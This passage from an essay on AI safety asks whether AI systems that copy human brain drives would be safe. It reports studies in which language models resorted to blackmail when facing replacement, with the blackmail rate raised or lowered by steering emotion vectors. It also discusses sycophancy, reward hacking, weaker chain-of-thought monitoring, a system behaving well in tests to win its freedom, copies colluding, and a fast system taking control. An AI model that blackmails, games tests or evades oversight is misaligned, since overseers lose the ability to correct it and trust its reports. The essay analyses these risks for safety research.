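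The result doesn't apply if something keeps the omitted goods from falling very far. In the example, if a rule prevented $w$ from dropping below 1.5, the system would stop at $a = 2.5$. The overall value would be 1.69, slightly better than at the start.

A system could also leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this solves the problem in their model, but they expect it to be difficult in practice because there are many omitted attributes and nobody knows them all. They are more interested in having people update the objective regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the system might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

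The model also assumes that the system never stops optimising, which might not be true of a brain-derived system. People who want approval still get tired, satisfied or bored. A brain-derived system might stop long before the bottom row, but only if its developers had copied these limits as well as the wish for approval.

### Fragile values and near misses

Boredom is also the main example in Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Another imagined mind values human feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would enjoy the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. He concludes that losing any one of several values would make the future nearly worthless, although he accepts that some losses would do less damage.

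One objection is that any intelligent system would develop something like boredom, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky replies that a system needs only enough exploration to find a good option, which it can then repeat forever. He sees the human desire for steady novelty as a product of human evolution that other minds needn't share.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems give this worry a precise form, but only under their assumptions. The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier posts for much of its argument. It is also about a system whose goals shape the whole future. An assistant that never got bored might be quite safe, and even useful, as long as people kept making their own decisions.

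In the essay's examples, the future is mostly empty or dull. Copying a harmful drive could lead to something worse. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that a slightly misaligned AI system might cause far more suffering than a completely misaligned one. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but keeping suffering minds in existence would not serve that goal. A system with a distorted version of human values might keep people alive, or create new minds, and treat them terribly.

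The stakes could include severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that this risk is comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. They also think superintelligent AI could help prevent such suffering.

Brain-derived systems may be especially exposed to near misses, because they could contain the mechanisms for caring about other people's feelings. In Byrnes's proposed circuit, for example, mistaking a friend for an enemy would be enough to turn compassion into spite. An indifferent system lacks these mechanisms, so it would treat people according only to whether they were useful or in the way.

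This shows that a near miss can be worse than indifference, but not that it usually would be. The worst outcomes require an error that reverses a value, or one that makes a system want minds to exist without wanting them to be happy. Many errors would be milder. For example, a system with weak sympathy would still have some reason to prevent suffering, unlike an indifferent one.

The argument also compares systems only by the suffering they cause. Someone who thinks human extinction is the worst outcome might accept a small risk of a cruel system to avoid a large risk of an indifferent one.

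### The right drives in the wrong proportions

Even if every copied drive were useful in people, an imbalance between drives could cause serious trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines one kind of imbalance, in which an objective gives some reward for a means that has no value in itself. In its central example, an agent can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards a goal, or it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward, $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again.

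Suppose the developers' objective mistakenly gives the agent a reward of $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state, where $M$ is the reward for reaching the goal. If, for example, $M$ is 100 and each trip to the goal and back takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average reward of 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. The agent does best by never reaching the goal, even though reaching it once yields twenty times the reward of one step in the intermediate state.

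The proof covers a specially constructed example, so it doesn't show how often real objectives have this flaw. But human drives are plausible candidates. Yudkowsky describes them as steps towards reproduction that evolution made us want for their own sake. Similarly, developers might give an AI system a desire for approval because that desire usually leads to helpful conduct. The system could get small amounts of approval constantly, while a hard, useful task would bring a large amount once. It might then prefer pleasant conversations to the task, even if it also cared about the task's result.

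To detect this problem, developers would need to know how strong each of the system's drives is and how often its surroundings satisfy that drive, as well as which drives it has. A person and a machine with identical drives could still behave differently, because the machine might receive praise from thousands of people at once.

### Do all the parts have to be right?

If missing drives, harmful drives and bad proportions can each ruin a system, success might seem very unlikely. Suppose human decency depends on twenty parts, and developers have an independent 90% chance of copying each one correctly. The chance of getting all twenty right is then $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

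The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the parts are independent, which is unlikely. In Byrnes's account, for example, a single circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, so developers who copied one correctly would probably have copied much of the other. Copying all the parts might also depend on the same method of studying the brain.

Suppose the method has an 80% chance of being sound, and each part has a 99% chance of being right if it is sound and a 54% chance if it is flawed. Each part still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of getting all twenty right rises to about 65%. The disadvantage is that failures would also occur together, since a flawed method would get about nine of the twenty parts wrong on average.

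A system also may not need every part. If any 18 of the twenty are enough, the chance of success is about 68% even when the parts are independent. There is some reason to expect this kind of tolerance, because people differ widely in how much sympathy, jealousy or ambition they feel, and most of them are still decent. If decency depended on getting many settings exactly right, this variation would leave far fewer people decent.

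But ordinary variation among people is a limited guide to how an AI with only some human drives would behave. Most people have some amount of every common social drive, whereas a machine might have none of a drive or a thousand times the usual amount. The patients with early prefrontal damage suggest that people can tolerate a range of differences but be badly affected by a loss outside that range.

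A weak drive may also be much better than a missing one. The theorem about omitted goods says nothing about a system that cares about welfare too little, because such a system still includes welfare in its objective. Suppose the system in the earlier example maximises $-e^{-a} - k\,e^{-w}$, where $k$ is the strength of its sympathy compared with what people would want. It then ends up in these states:

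| Strength of sympathy ($k$) | Final welfare ($w$) | Overall value ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0 | its minimum | −52.60 if the minimum is −4 |

With a tenth of the proper amount of sympathy, the system does slightly more harm than good, measured against the starting value of 1.58, and with no sympathy it is catastrophic.

The benefit of weak sympathy depends on how it changes with suffering. In this example, the system gives each further loss of welfare more weight than the last, so it eventually stops trading welfare for approval. If it instead valued a unit of welfare at a tenth of a unit of approval, however badly off people were, it would always gain by making the trade, and welfare would fall to its minimum just as if the system had no sympathy. Developers who could copy sympathy only imperfectly might therefore do better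 to preserve how it grows with another person's distress than to get its average strength right.

### Human patterns in language models

No working system has copied human drives, but language models have picked up human patterns from text, including some unpleasant ones. In February 2023, Sydney, a chatbot in an AI-powered version of the Bing search engine, told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers. According to The Transmitter, it also declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney's training text came from the internet and may have included people's hostile exchanges on social media.

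In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated how such patterns affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. They then added or subtracted a vector while the model was working to test whether the pattern affected what the model did.

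In 2025, Lynch and colleagues placed models in simulated companies and found that models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Sofroniew and colleagues used a version of this test in which the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

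Without intervention, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector reduced the rate to zero. These figures come from an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) says the released version rarely behaves this way.

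Other results resemble the effects of a missing protective drive. When the researchers reduced the "nervous" vector, blackmail became more common. The model's responses seemed confident and contained few moral reservations, whereas they normally included some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when the model went ahead. A developer might be tempted to leave nervousness out of a brain-derived system because it is unpleasant, but it can restrain bad conduct.

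A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over the executive.

In ordinary conversations, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people when it should have corrected them. Subtracting them made it needlessly harsh. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the balance of a trusted adviser, who can be warm and still disagree, or trying to separate the model's emotional tone from its tendency to agree.

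The experiments show that human-like patterns can influence an AI system's choices even if the system feels nothing, but not that the model has inherited a human fear of death. Lynch and colleagues observed blackmail in response to goal conflicts as well as threats of replacement, and the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a desperate character. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in biological brains from those in a language model.

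Learning from text is also quite different from copying a drive. A model learns about desperation because the concept helps it predict what people in a text will say or do next. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors in a model represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a sad person usually stays sad from one sentence to the next. Language models also have no evolved biological circuits for processing emotion.

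*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that a model can learn how fear, anger, joy and shame relate to each other without having emotions that regulate its own conduct. Changing the model's behaviour with an emotion vector doesn't rule this out, because a concept that helps a model predict text will also affect the text it writes. Better evidence that a model has such emotions would be an internal state that followed its own history and circumstances and couldn't be fully explained by the human emotion concepts in its training text.

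In Byrnes's model, innate drives train the rest of the brain, so an error in a copied drive could affect everything the system later learned. By contrast, adding a "desperate" vector to a language model changes its behaviour only while researchers keep adding it.

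## Would a brain-derived system be easier to inspect and predict?

Developers who copied a human drive badly might still avoid harm if they noticed the mistake in time. They could look for it inside the system with the methods of neuroscience, which suit small copied circuits. They could also use psychology to interpret the system's behavior, but only if the system were close to a whole person.

### Predicting conduct with psychology

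Mineault and colleagues list "mutual understanding" among Bostrom's reasons for thinking that detailed brain simulations would be a safer route to AGI. People have a lifetime of practice working out what others think and feel, and they could use the same skills on a simulated person. The simulated person could also reason about real people.

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd and colleagues, 2017) extends this argument to neuromorphic AI. Bostrom did not, and he considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind. AI safety researchers usually warn against assuming that a machine will think like a person. The paper accepts this warning for other designs but makes an exception for AGI built by reverse-engineering human cognition. Such a system would share some of the mechanisms behind human behaviour, so comparisons with people would have a real basis.

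The paper responds to the claim that neuromorphic AGI is especially dangerous by arguing that nobody can fully verify any AGI. The real world is too unpredictable for developers to list every situation in advance, and they can't compute whether every possible action would be acceptable. If this is right, developers who choose a neuromorphic design lose no guarantee that another design would have given them, and they can also compare the system with people.

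The paper also argues that drives such as curiosity and the wish for social contact help a mind develop its abilities, so a system's drives and intelligence would be hard to separate. This matters for prediction because human-like thinking would then be a sign of human-like motives. Byrnes's model implies the opposite, since his Learning Subsystem would learn from any reward function developers attached to it.

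Jilk's *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* later called this a "devil you know" strategy. He thinks Bostrom's ranking dates from a time when researchers still hoped to prove that an AI system was safe. He argues that once they give up on certainty, they should prefer the approach people have the most experience with. He would make the whole system human-like, not just its perception, and raise it like a child, because people know far more about how children develop morally than about how an alien architecture would.

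This is a good argument against preferring a hypothetical AI that comes with proofs, but a weaker one against preferring language models, because developers now have years of experience with those too. Jilk also concedes that we can't know what goals a human-like AGI would have, any more than parents can know what their children will want as adults. Developers might predict from their experience with people that a lonely system will seek company, but they couldn't predict what a particular system would do with a great deal of power.

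### Could a psychiatrist screen an emulation?

Eth thinks it would be much easier to screen an emulation for safety than an AI built from scratch, because psychiatrists already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies. They could interview the emulation and study the donor's past. Unlike with a human patient, they could also repeat an interview without the emulation remembering the first one, because developers could restore it to an earlier saved state.

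Psychiatric tests work because certain answers and habits tend to predict how people later behave. Nobody knows whether this connection would hold in an altered copy of a brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 candidate emulations are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. About 0.6% of those that pass will be dangerous. If copying has changed the usual signs of danger, so that the test catches only half of the dangerous ones, the figure rises to about 2.8%. Nearly the same number would pass in both cases, so developers couldn't tell from the results whether the test had become less accurate.

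Familiar behaviour can come from unfamiliar mechanisms. The emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds and then drifts away is hypothetical, but language models are a real example. Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors suggests that a model can write convincingly as a sad person without the lasting mood that people would expect in a friend.

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a researcher who co-wrote the 2017 paper still endorses much of its logic but no longer shares its optimistic conclusions. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and even people who have them do not reliably behave well outside their usual social setting. According to the essay, it would be dangerous to assume an AGI is aligned because people who behave similarly are mostly harmless.

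The same essay nevertheless describes a use for comparisons with people, who are also goal-directed, unpredictable, deceptive and sometimes dangerous. These comparisons are safer for identifying risks than for ruling them out. If people deceive each other to keep their jobs, developers should check whether a human-like system would too, and they lose little if it wouldn't. But to conclude that a system is safe because a person like it would be, they need to know that the two don't differ in any important way.

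A reader of Jilk's essay objected that even small errors in the copy would make it much less safe. A mind could be very close to human and still have paranoid delusions. Psychiatrists would probably notice an obvious case, but the reader was more worried about a system that was sane enough to do useful AI research but had an insane plan for making AI safe. Human colleagues can usually stop one person with such a plan, but the system might think much faster than they do.

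Mineault and colleagues point out that faster systems are generally harder to predict. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation could change a lot between weekly appointments with a psychiatrist. Developers could run it more slowly, but they would lose much of its benefit.

Greater size could cause similar problems. In the twelfth part of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes imagines an AGI with ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain, and says he doesn't know whether the extra intelligence would change its motives. He also doubts that inspecting such a system and testing it in a closed environment would be enough to show that it was safe, although he thinks both would help.

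### What a digital twin makes possible

Researchers can already try using neuroscience to inspect models of small brain regions, since this doesn't require a model of a whole person. A mouse gets tired, moves about and can look at only so many pictures in a session, but researchers can show as many as they like to its digital twin, a model of part of its brain. They can also read the state of every unit in the model, switch units off, and repeat an experiment under exactly the same conditions.

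Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used these advantages to find out which images neurons in mouse V1 respond to most strongly. They trained a twin on recordings of thousands of neurons. For each neuron $i$, they then looked for the image

$$x_i^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the response that the network predicts for image $x$. The search adjusts the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the predicted response, while keeping the image's contrast within limits. It would be impractical to run such a search on a live animal for thousands of neurons.

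Many of the images that Walker and colleagues found had corners, checkerboard patterns and other features more complicated than the blurred stripes that V1 neurons respond to best, according to textbooks. When the researchers showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded more strongly to them than to the comparison images. The researchers had therefore used the twin to learn something about the animal that nobody had put into the model.

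Models with more biological detail can also help explain how a circuit works. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026) describes a network that learned a card-sorting task, in which it had to match cards by shape or colour and work out from feedback when the rule had changed. The network contained excitatory cells and three types of inhibitory cell found in the cortex. Its activity patterns under the two rules were almost at right angles to each other, which kept the rules separate. When researchers switched off one type of inhibitory cell, the patterns moved closer together and the network did no better than chance. Cells of that type normally help let the relevant feature through and block the other.

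Another model in the same review used the connectome of the cortex to simulate monkeys reporting whether they had seen a faint stimulus. Monkeys sometimes report a stimulus that wasn't there, and activity in part of their prefrontal cortex appears to rise gradually when averaged over many such trials. In single runs of the model, however, the activity jumped suddenly, at a different moment each time, and averaging the runs made the rise look gradual. The model therefore predicts sudden jumps in single trials, which researchers can test in monkeys.

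All these studies use a model to learn about a brain. A safety inspector would want to learn about the model itself. Its errors about the mouse would therefore matter only if the inspector relied on textbook knowledge of mouse brains to interpret it, because the model's internal steps might not match the animal's.

### The microprocessor test

Researchers can seldom check whether neuroscience methods give the right answer, because nobody fully understands how any brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of the Atari 2600, an early games console, and used three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, in place of an animal's behaviour.

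The researchers removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain region. Some removals stopped only one of the games, but transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be wrong to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The researchers also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, as some neurons' activity does, but they could learn little from these matches about what the transistors do. Another method partly succeeded, picking out activity related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory, but none of the methods revealed how the chip organises its processing.

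Jonas and Kording write that many neuroscientists believe their main problem is a lack of data. Jonas and Kording had practically unlimited data about the chip and could run any experiment they wanted, so their result weakens the hope that a brain-derived system would be easy to understand simply because developers could see all of it. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering because interventions on the processor could not explain how it worked, even though its operations fit on a flow chart.

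Jonas and Kording criticised methods that researchers use naively, and their study doesn't show that neuroscience can never explain a circuit. In the card-sorting model, an intervention did help to identify a mechanism, but the researchers were testing a specific hypothesis about what certain cells do. A safety inspector might not know what to look for.

A brain may also be harder to understand than a chip. Engineers can describe a processor level by level, from transistors to logic gates to larger modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy or what its modules would be.

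Xiao-Jing Wang thinks the value of models trained on brain data to neuroscience depends on whether they can explain mechanisms as well as make predictions. Researchers sometimes match each layer of an artificial network to the visual area whose scans it predicts best. In one such comparison, the order of the matched layers correlated with the anatomical order of the areas at about 0.6, which accounts for only about 36% of the variation. Wang calls the approach "at best descriptive". He prefers models built from a connectome, in which every area has a counterpart in the brain from the start. An inspector would then know which brain area each part of the model came from, but would still have to find out what that part does.

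### Compared with a language model

A language model has the same advantages over a mouse that a digital twin does. Developers can read every unit of the model, give it unlimited inputs, and change its internal activity to see what happens, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the "desperate" vector. A brain-derived system would be easier to inspect than a language model only if its origin in the brain made more than this possible.

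The valley argument usually compares neuromorphic AI with a much tidier system than a language model, although even Eth notes that people often think of de novo AGI as an extension of machine learning.

Neuroscience can sometimes suggest what to look for in an artificial neural network that wasn't copied from a brain. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models contain a structure like the one proposed by global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Xiao-Jing Wang's review describes a model of the primate cortex that implements a version of this theory. If similar ideas are useful for understanding both brains and language models, people who study language models can already get some of the supposed benefit of brain-derived AI.

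Another advantage of language models is that many write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. This advantage may not last. OpenAI's safety overview of September 2026 reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, which means the written reasoning had become a less useful guide to the model's conduct. A brain-derived system might not produce any written reasoning. An emulated person could describe their thoughts aloud, but could also leave things out or lie.

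Brain-like wiring could also make inspection harder. Xiao-Jing Wang notes that most of today's deep networks pass signals forward from layer to layer, whereas the cortex has many local loops and connections that run backwards between areas. A researcher can follow a signal through a forward network one layer at a time. In a circuit full of loops, the parts affect one another, so it is harder to tell which one caused a decision.

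Nobody has compared the two kinds of system directly. Researchers could train a brain-derived network and an ordinary one to do the same task equally well, hide the same flaw in both, and measure how long independent teams take to find it. As in the microprocessor study, the researchers would know the right answer and could check the teams' findings against it.

### Do brain-like modules help?

Developers could try to make a network easier to inspect by giving it parts that correspond to known systems in the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* by dividing the layers of an ordinary language model into four modules, based on brain networks for language, logical reasoning, social reasoning and knowledge about the world. They trained each module on examples from its own domain, and trained a router to send each word or part of a word to one of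 the modules. They then trained the whole model on a broad set of tasks.

The modules kept their specialities. Removing one substantially reduced the model's performance on tests of the matching ability. The researchers could also steer the model by sending more of the text through a chosen module, for example to favour social over logical reasoning. The model performed as well as or better than comparable models, so the extra structure did not make it less capable.

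This helps an inspector, who can see which module is active and override the router. But the *Donkey Kong* transistor is a reason to be careful with the modules' labels. If a model fails social tests without its social module, it needs that module for social reasoning, which could include both comforting someone and manipulating them. An inspector would still have to examine the network inside the module, which is an ordinary trained one.

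The experiment also took very little from neuroscience. The researchers borrowed only a broad division of labour, and the training examples taught each module its speciality. Dividing a model into sensible parts that aren't based on the brain, such as one for planning and one for checking facts, might help an inspector just as much.

### How much of the messiness objection remains

For the partial copies that researchers could build soon, the claim about inspection has better support than the claim about prediction. Researchers have learned things by taking small brain-derived models apart, and have confirmed some of the results in animals. No neuromorphic AGI exists, so nobody has used psychology to predict how one behaves, and the argument for doing so weakens with each difference between the system and a person. It would be strongest for a faithful emulation running at human speed in familiar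 surroundings.

The better-supported claim is only that people can inspect brain-derived models. The evidence doesn't show that they are easier to inspect than other trained networks. This still weakens the falling half of Eth's J-curve, which assumes that each step towards the brain makes a system messier and harder to align. Adding some brain scans to a speech network's training, or dividing a language model into brain-like modules, leaves the system about as hard to inspect as before. The left-hand end of the curve should therefore start lower than Bostrom hoped and be nearly flat.

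A brain-derived system could still become harder to inspect and predict as it copies more of the brain. A system that reproduced the cortex's loops, its chemical signals and the computation inside its neurons would probably be harder to interpret than today's language models. It might also be too unlike a person for a psychiatrist's experience to apply. Developers would then struggle to explain or predict the system until the copy was close enough to a whole person for psychology to become useful.

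## Would a complete set of human drives be enough for safety?

Suppose developers avoid every failure described so far. They build a system with all the human drives in their ordinary proportions, raise it well, and find that it behaves like a decent person. Nobody can do this today. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would produce the good prosocial motivations a sufficiently human-like AGI would need. But if even this system would be unsafe, copying human drives more accurately won't be enough to make AI safe.

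### Why human drives are a reasonable start

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and many are trustworthy. In *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, Berg (2021) argues that fully understanding the brain's algorithms would have to include knowing how to build a general intelligence at least as aligned with our values as the typical human brain.

The typical brain is a modest standard. In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes claims that some exceptional people have ended up with roughly the motivations we would want an AGI to have. He says that Yudkowsky has endorsed a similar statement and named Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI risk, as examples. But Byrnes adds that the algorithms and life experience behind these motivations will both be hard or impossible to match exactly in an AGI.

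A system could also have human values without caring about humans. Many human drives concern oneself, so a system with an exact copy of them would want comfort and status for itself. Two people with identical drives can fight over the same house. They usually don't, partly because they sympathise with each other and partly because each knows the other can fight back, call for help or tell the neighbours.

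### Ten times the resources

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Berg's essay, doubts that trustworthy people are good evidence about more capable minds of the same design. He suspects that our cognitive limits help shape how our concepts and morals develop. If so, developers might easily learn to make a brain-like AI trustworthy at human level, but never learn to make it trustworthy when the same design has ten times the resources.

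His doubt concerns the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis held for brains, developers could add intelligence without changing the goals. But some human morality may be a way of coping with limited intelligence. For example, a rule against lying helps people who can't foresee the results of every lie, but a mind that could foresee them might see less need for it.

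Byrnes replies that people who are exceptionally good at inventing nanotechnology don't seem to have worse motivations than anyone else, and he doesn't immediately see what would go wrong if they were even better at it. He asks whether Steiner would expect to become malign if he had more time to reflect, more working memory and a longer attention span. This is a fair point about differences within the human range, but that range is narrow, and even the most gifted inventor sleeps, ages and depends on other people. Byrnes wonders whether they really disagree, since Steiner is saying that the approach might fail and he is saying that it might succeed.

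Besides improving someone's memory, more computing power could also make the system faster or allow thousands of copies to run, and each of these changes would weaken different human safeguards.

### Speed and copies

People correct each other all the time, and a friend's disapproving look can stop a bad idea within seconds. To a system running 1,000 times faster than a person, an hour's wait for a reply would feel like six weeks, so it would probably act without one. Within two months it would also have experienced more time than any human has, and nobody knows what would happen to a person's values over so long a life.

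Speed could also disrupt the drives. To such a system, a two-second cry of pain would seem to last more than half an hour, and the innate detectors behind sympathy in Byrnes's account might not recognise it. Developers could adjust the detectors or slow the system down when it dealt with people. Nobody has run a human-like mind at such speeds, so there is no direct evidence about any of this.

Copying an AI system weakens a safeguard that comes from the differences between people. Someone who wants to abuse a powerful position usually needs helpers, and any of them might refuse or report the plan. If a plot needs ten people, each with an independent 5% chance of taking part, the chance that all ten agree is about one in ten trillion. If it instead needs ten identical copies of a system that has a 5% chance of taking part, and the copies all decide the same way, the chance that all ten agree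 is 5%.

The real difference would be smaller, because human plotters choose accomplices who are likely to agree, and copies gradually become less alike as they have different experiences. Copying can also help, because if the original would never join such a plot, its fresh copies wouldn't either. The developers' choice of the original would therefore matter much more.

### Self-modification and isolation

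A person who finds guilt inconvenient can't delete it, but an AI system with access to its own code might be able to. The nearest human example is drug addiction, in which people sometimes pursue reward directly, even when this does great harm to everything else they care about. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on how people resemble unsafe AI, tentatively pairs addiction with reward hacking, in which an AI system collects reward without doing what its developers wanted.

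Many people would refuse a pill that removed their compassion, because they care about what would then happen to their friends. A system might make the same choice if it identified with its compassion. Byrnes warns of a system that has good motivations towards people but regards them as foreign. Such a system might behave well only until it could remove those motivations.

Reflection could also change what a system wants. One of Byrnes's critics finds it plausible that people who thought for long enough would choose to stimulate their own reward directly. If so, human-like AI systems might want the world's resources for their own pleasure. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that any amount of reflection would make him content with a future without friendship and compassion, although he has some worries about the effects of technology.

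Isolation would remove the people who normally notice when someone's ideas have become strange. The critic of emulation research describes an uploaded person as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, but still thinks the risk would be worth taking, given the danger from other AI. Byrnes's evidence about severe neglect concerns children, so it is a poor guide to how isolation would affect an uploaded adult.

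Developers could place several emulated people together in a familiar and supportive virtual world. This would give them company and protect them from manipulation and from situations no human has faced. But it would also keep them from much of the work developers would want them to do.

### Power over people who cannot push back

According to a forum comment quoted on Issawiki, human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and it often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power. If so, a faithful copy of ordinary friendliness would become less friendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself. The commenter calls this a pessimistic thought and gives no evidence.

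Psychology experiments provide less evidence that power makes people cruel than their fame suggests. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because some guards had become abusive. It later emerged that his team had encouraged the guards to be tough, so some may have been doing what they thought he wanted. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a mock prison with the BBC about thirty years later, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The two studies differed in many ways, but together they don't show that power reliably makes people cruel.

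Research on milder feelings of power has also been hard to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that holding an expansive posture for two minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015, participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks didn't change. In any case, holding an expansive posture is very different from having power over someone.

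The way people treat animals may be a better guide, because the gap in power is large and permanent. A commenter on Berg's essay gives pet ownership as an example of intelligent creatures serving the interests of less intelligent ones. But Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, note that most cows don't get a happy life to make up for their suffering, because many people prefer cheaper meat. Human drives are compatible with both outcomes, so a powerful system with those drives might treat people as we treat pets or as we treat cattle.

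The commenter's other example is a fungus that controls the behaviour of ants. Berg replies that this control is brief and ends with the ant's death, whereas people would need an AGI to stay aligned permanently.

In Byrnes's model of sympathy, power could weaken concern for others without removing any drive. In the simplified formula for Anna's reaction to Ben's injury, her reward depends partly on her arousal, or how much is at stake for her. If she became so powerful that nothing Ben did could affect her, and her arousal fell from 0.5 to 0.05, her reward would change from −0.4 to −0.04, so his pain would still bother her but be much easier to ignore.

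Byrnes describes a similar effect on the wish for approval. If a friend admired and helped him no matter what he did, her admiration would come to matter less to him, and he would try to impress somebody who felt more important. For a very powerful AI, that might be another AI. The effect isn't inevitable, because love and other strong attachments can keep approval important between unequal people. But Byrnes is strongly concerned that the wish for approval would not work as a safeguard in an AGI.

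### Handing the world to the next generation

Byrnes thinks developers could give human-like AI systems social and moral drives that the developers approve of, and then accept whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think developers have to predict what that will be. Nobody knows what the next generation of humans will do, and their discoveries will change their minds, but most people are still happy to leave the world to them.

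He also argues that people do ethics by combining their ability to reason with their social and moral instincts. If this process can lead to good results in people, it can do so in an AI system that has both. If it can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it does about AI.

One objection is that long reflection could lead both humans and AI systems to a selfish conclusion: that they should look after themselves but cooperate with anyone strong enough to matter. Powerful AI systems would then cooperate with each other and ignore us, even though they had reasoned as we do from the same instincts. Byrnes answers that what counts as selfish depends on what someone wants, and that a drive towards friendship or compassion can be among a mind's strongest. He accepts that developers would have to think very carefully about whom those feelings were directed at.

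A second objection is that an AI with human drives might make mistakes that no one could later correct. The same critic is willing to trust the next generation only if it can't do something irreversible, such as fixing its values permanently. Until now, later generations have been able to correct most of what earlier ones got wrong. Young people also gain power gradually, while their parents can still object, and they share it with billions of others. A fast AI system with many copies might take over in a few months and never have to give up control.

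Byrnes agrees that a single dominant system would be an irreversible single point of failure. But he doubts that people can stop one from emerging, so he offers his approach as possibly the least bad plan. The comparison with the next generation is therefore a good reason to tolerate uncertainty about what our successors will value, but a much weaker reason to hand control to copies of a single mind.

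### Choosing whom to copy, and testing each step

Developers of an emulation could choose an exceptionally kind and stable donor, and developers of a neuromorphic system could choose the strength of each drive. Byrnes notes that some people care much more than others about status and self-aggrandisement, and he would like a setting in the source code to control this. Such choices might make an AI system safer than an ordinary person. But he also points out that we already know what humans are like, whereas programmers may not understand the effects of their changes.

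Selection relies on a person's record, and nobody has a record of acting with ten times the resources of a human. Steiner objects that good conduct at human level may not carry over to that situation. A record of treating patients, prisoners or employees well would still be useful, because these people can't easily resist mistreatment.

Increasing capability gradually would address the objection more directly. Developers could reach ten times the original resources in ten steps of about 26% each and test the system after every step. If morality depended on some human limit, they might notice the change while it was still small and return to the previous version.

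Testing could work well for speed and memory but less well for power, because giving a system real control over society would be dangerous. Developers could give it simulated control, but they would learn little if it knew the control was simulated. A mind with human self-awareness might behave well in tests to gain its freedom, as a prisoner might before a parole hearing. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to deceive it about whether its control was real.

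### What it could take to align Emma

Deceiving a system like this may wrong it. Bradley and Saad explore this problem through a fictional emulation called Emma, which a company creates in 2080 from averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The average is not a working mind, so engineers adjust it by trial and error. Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in states that come to resemble dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently.

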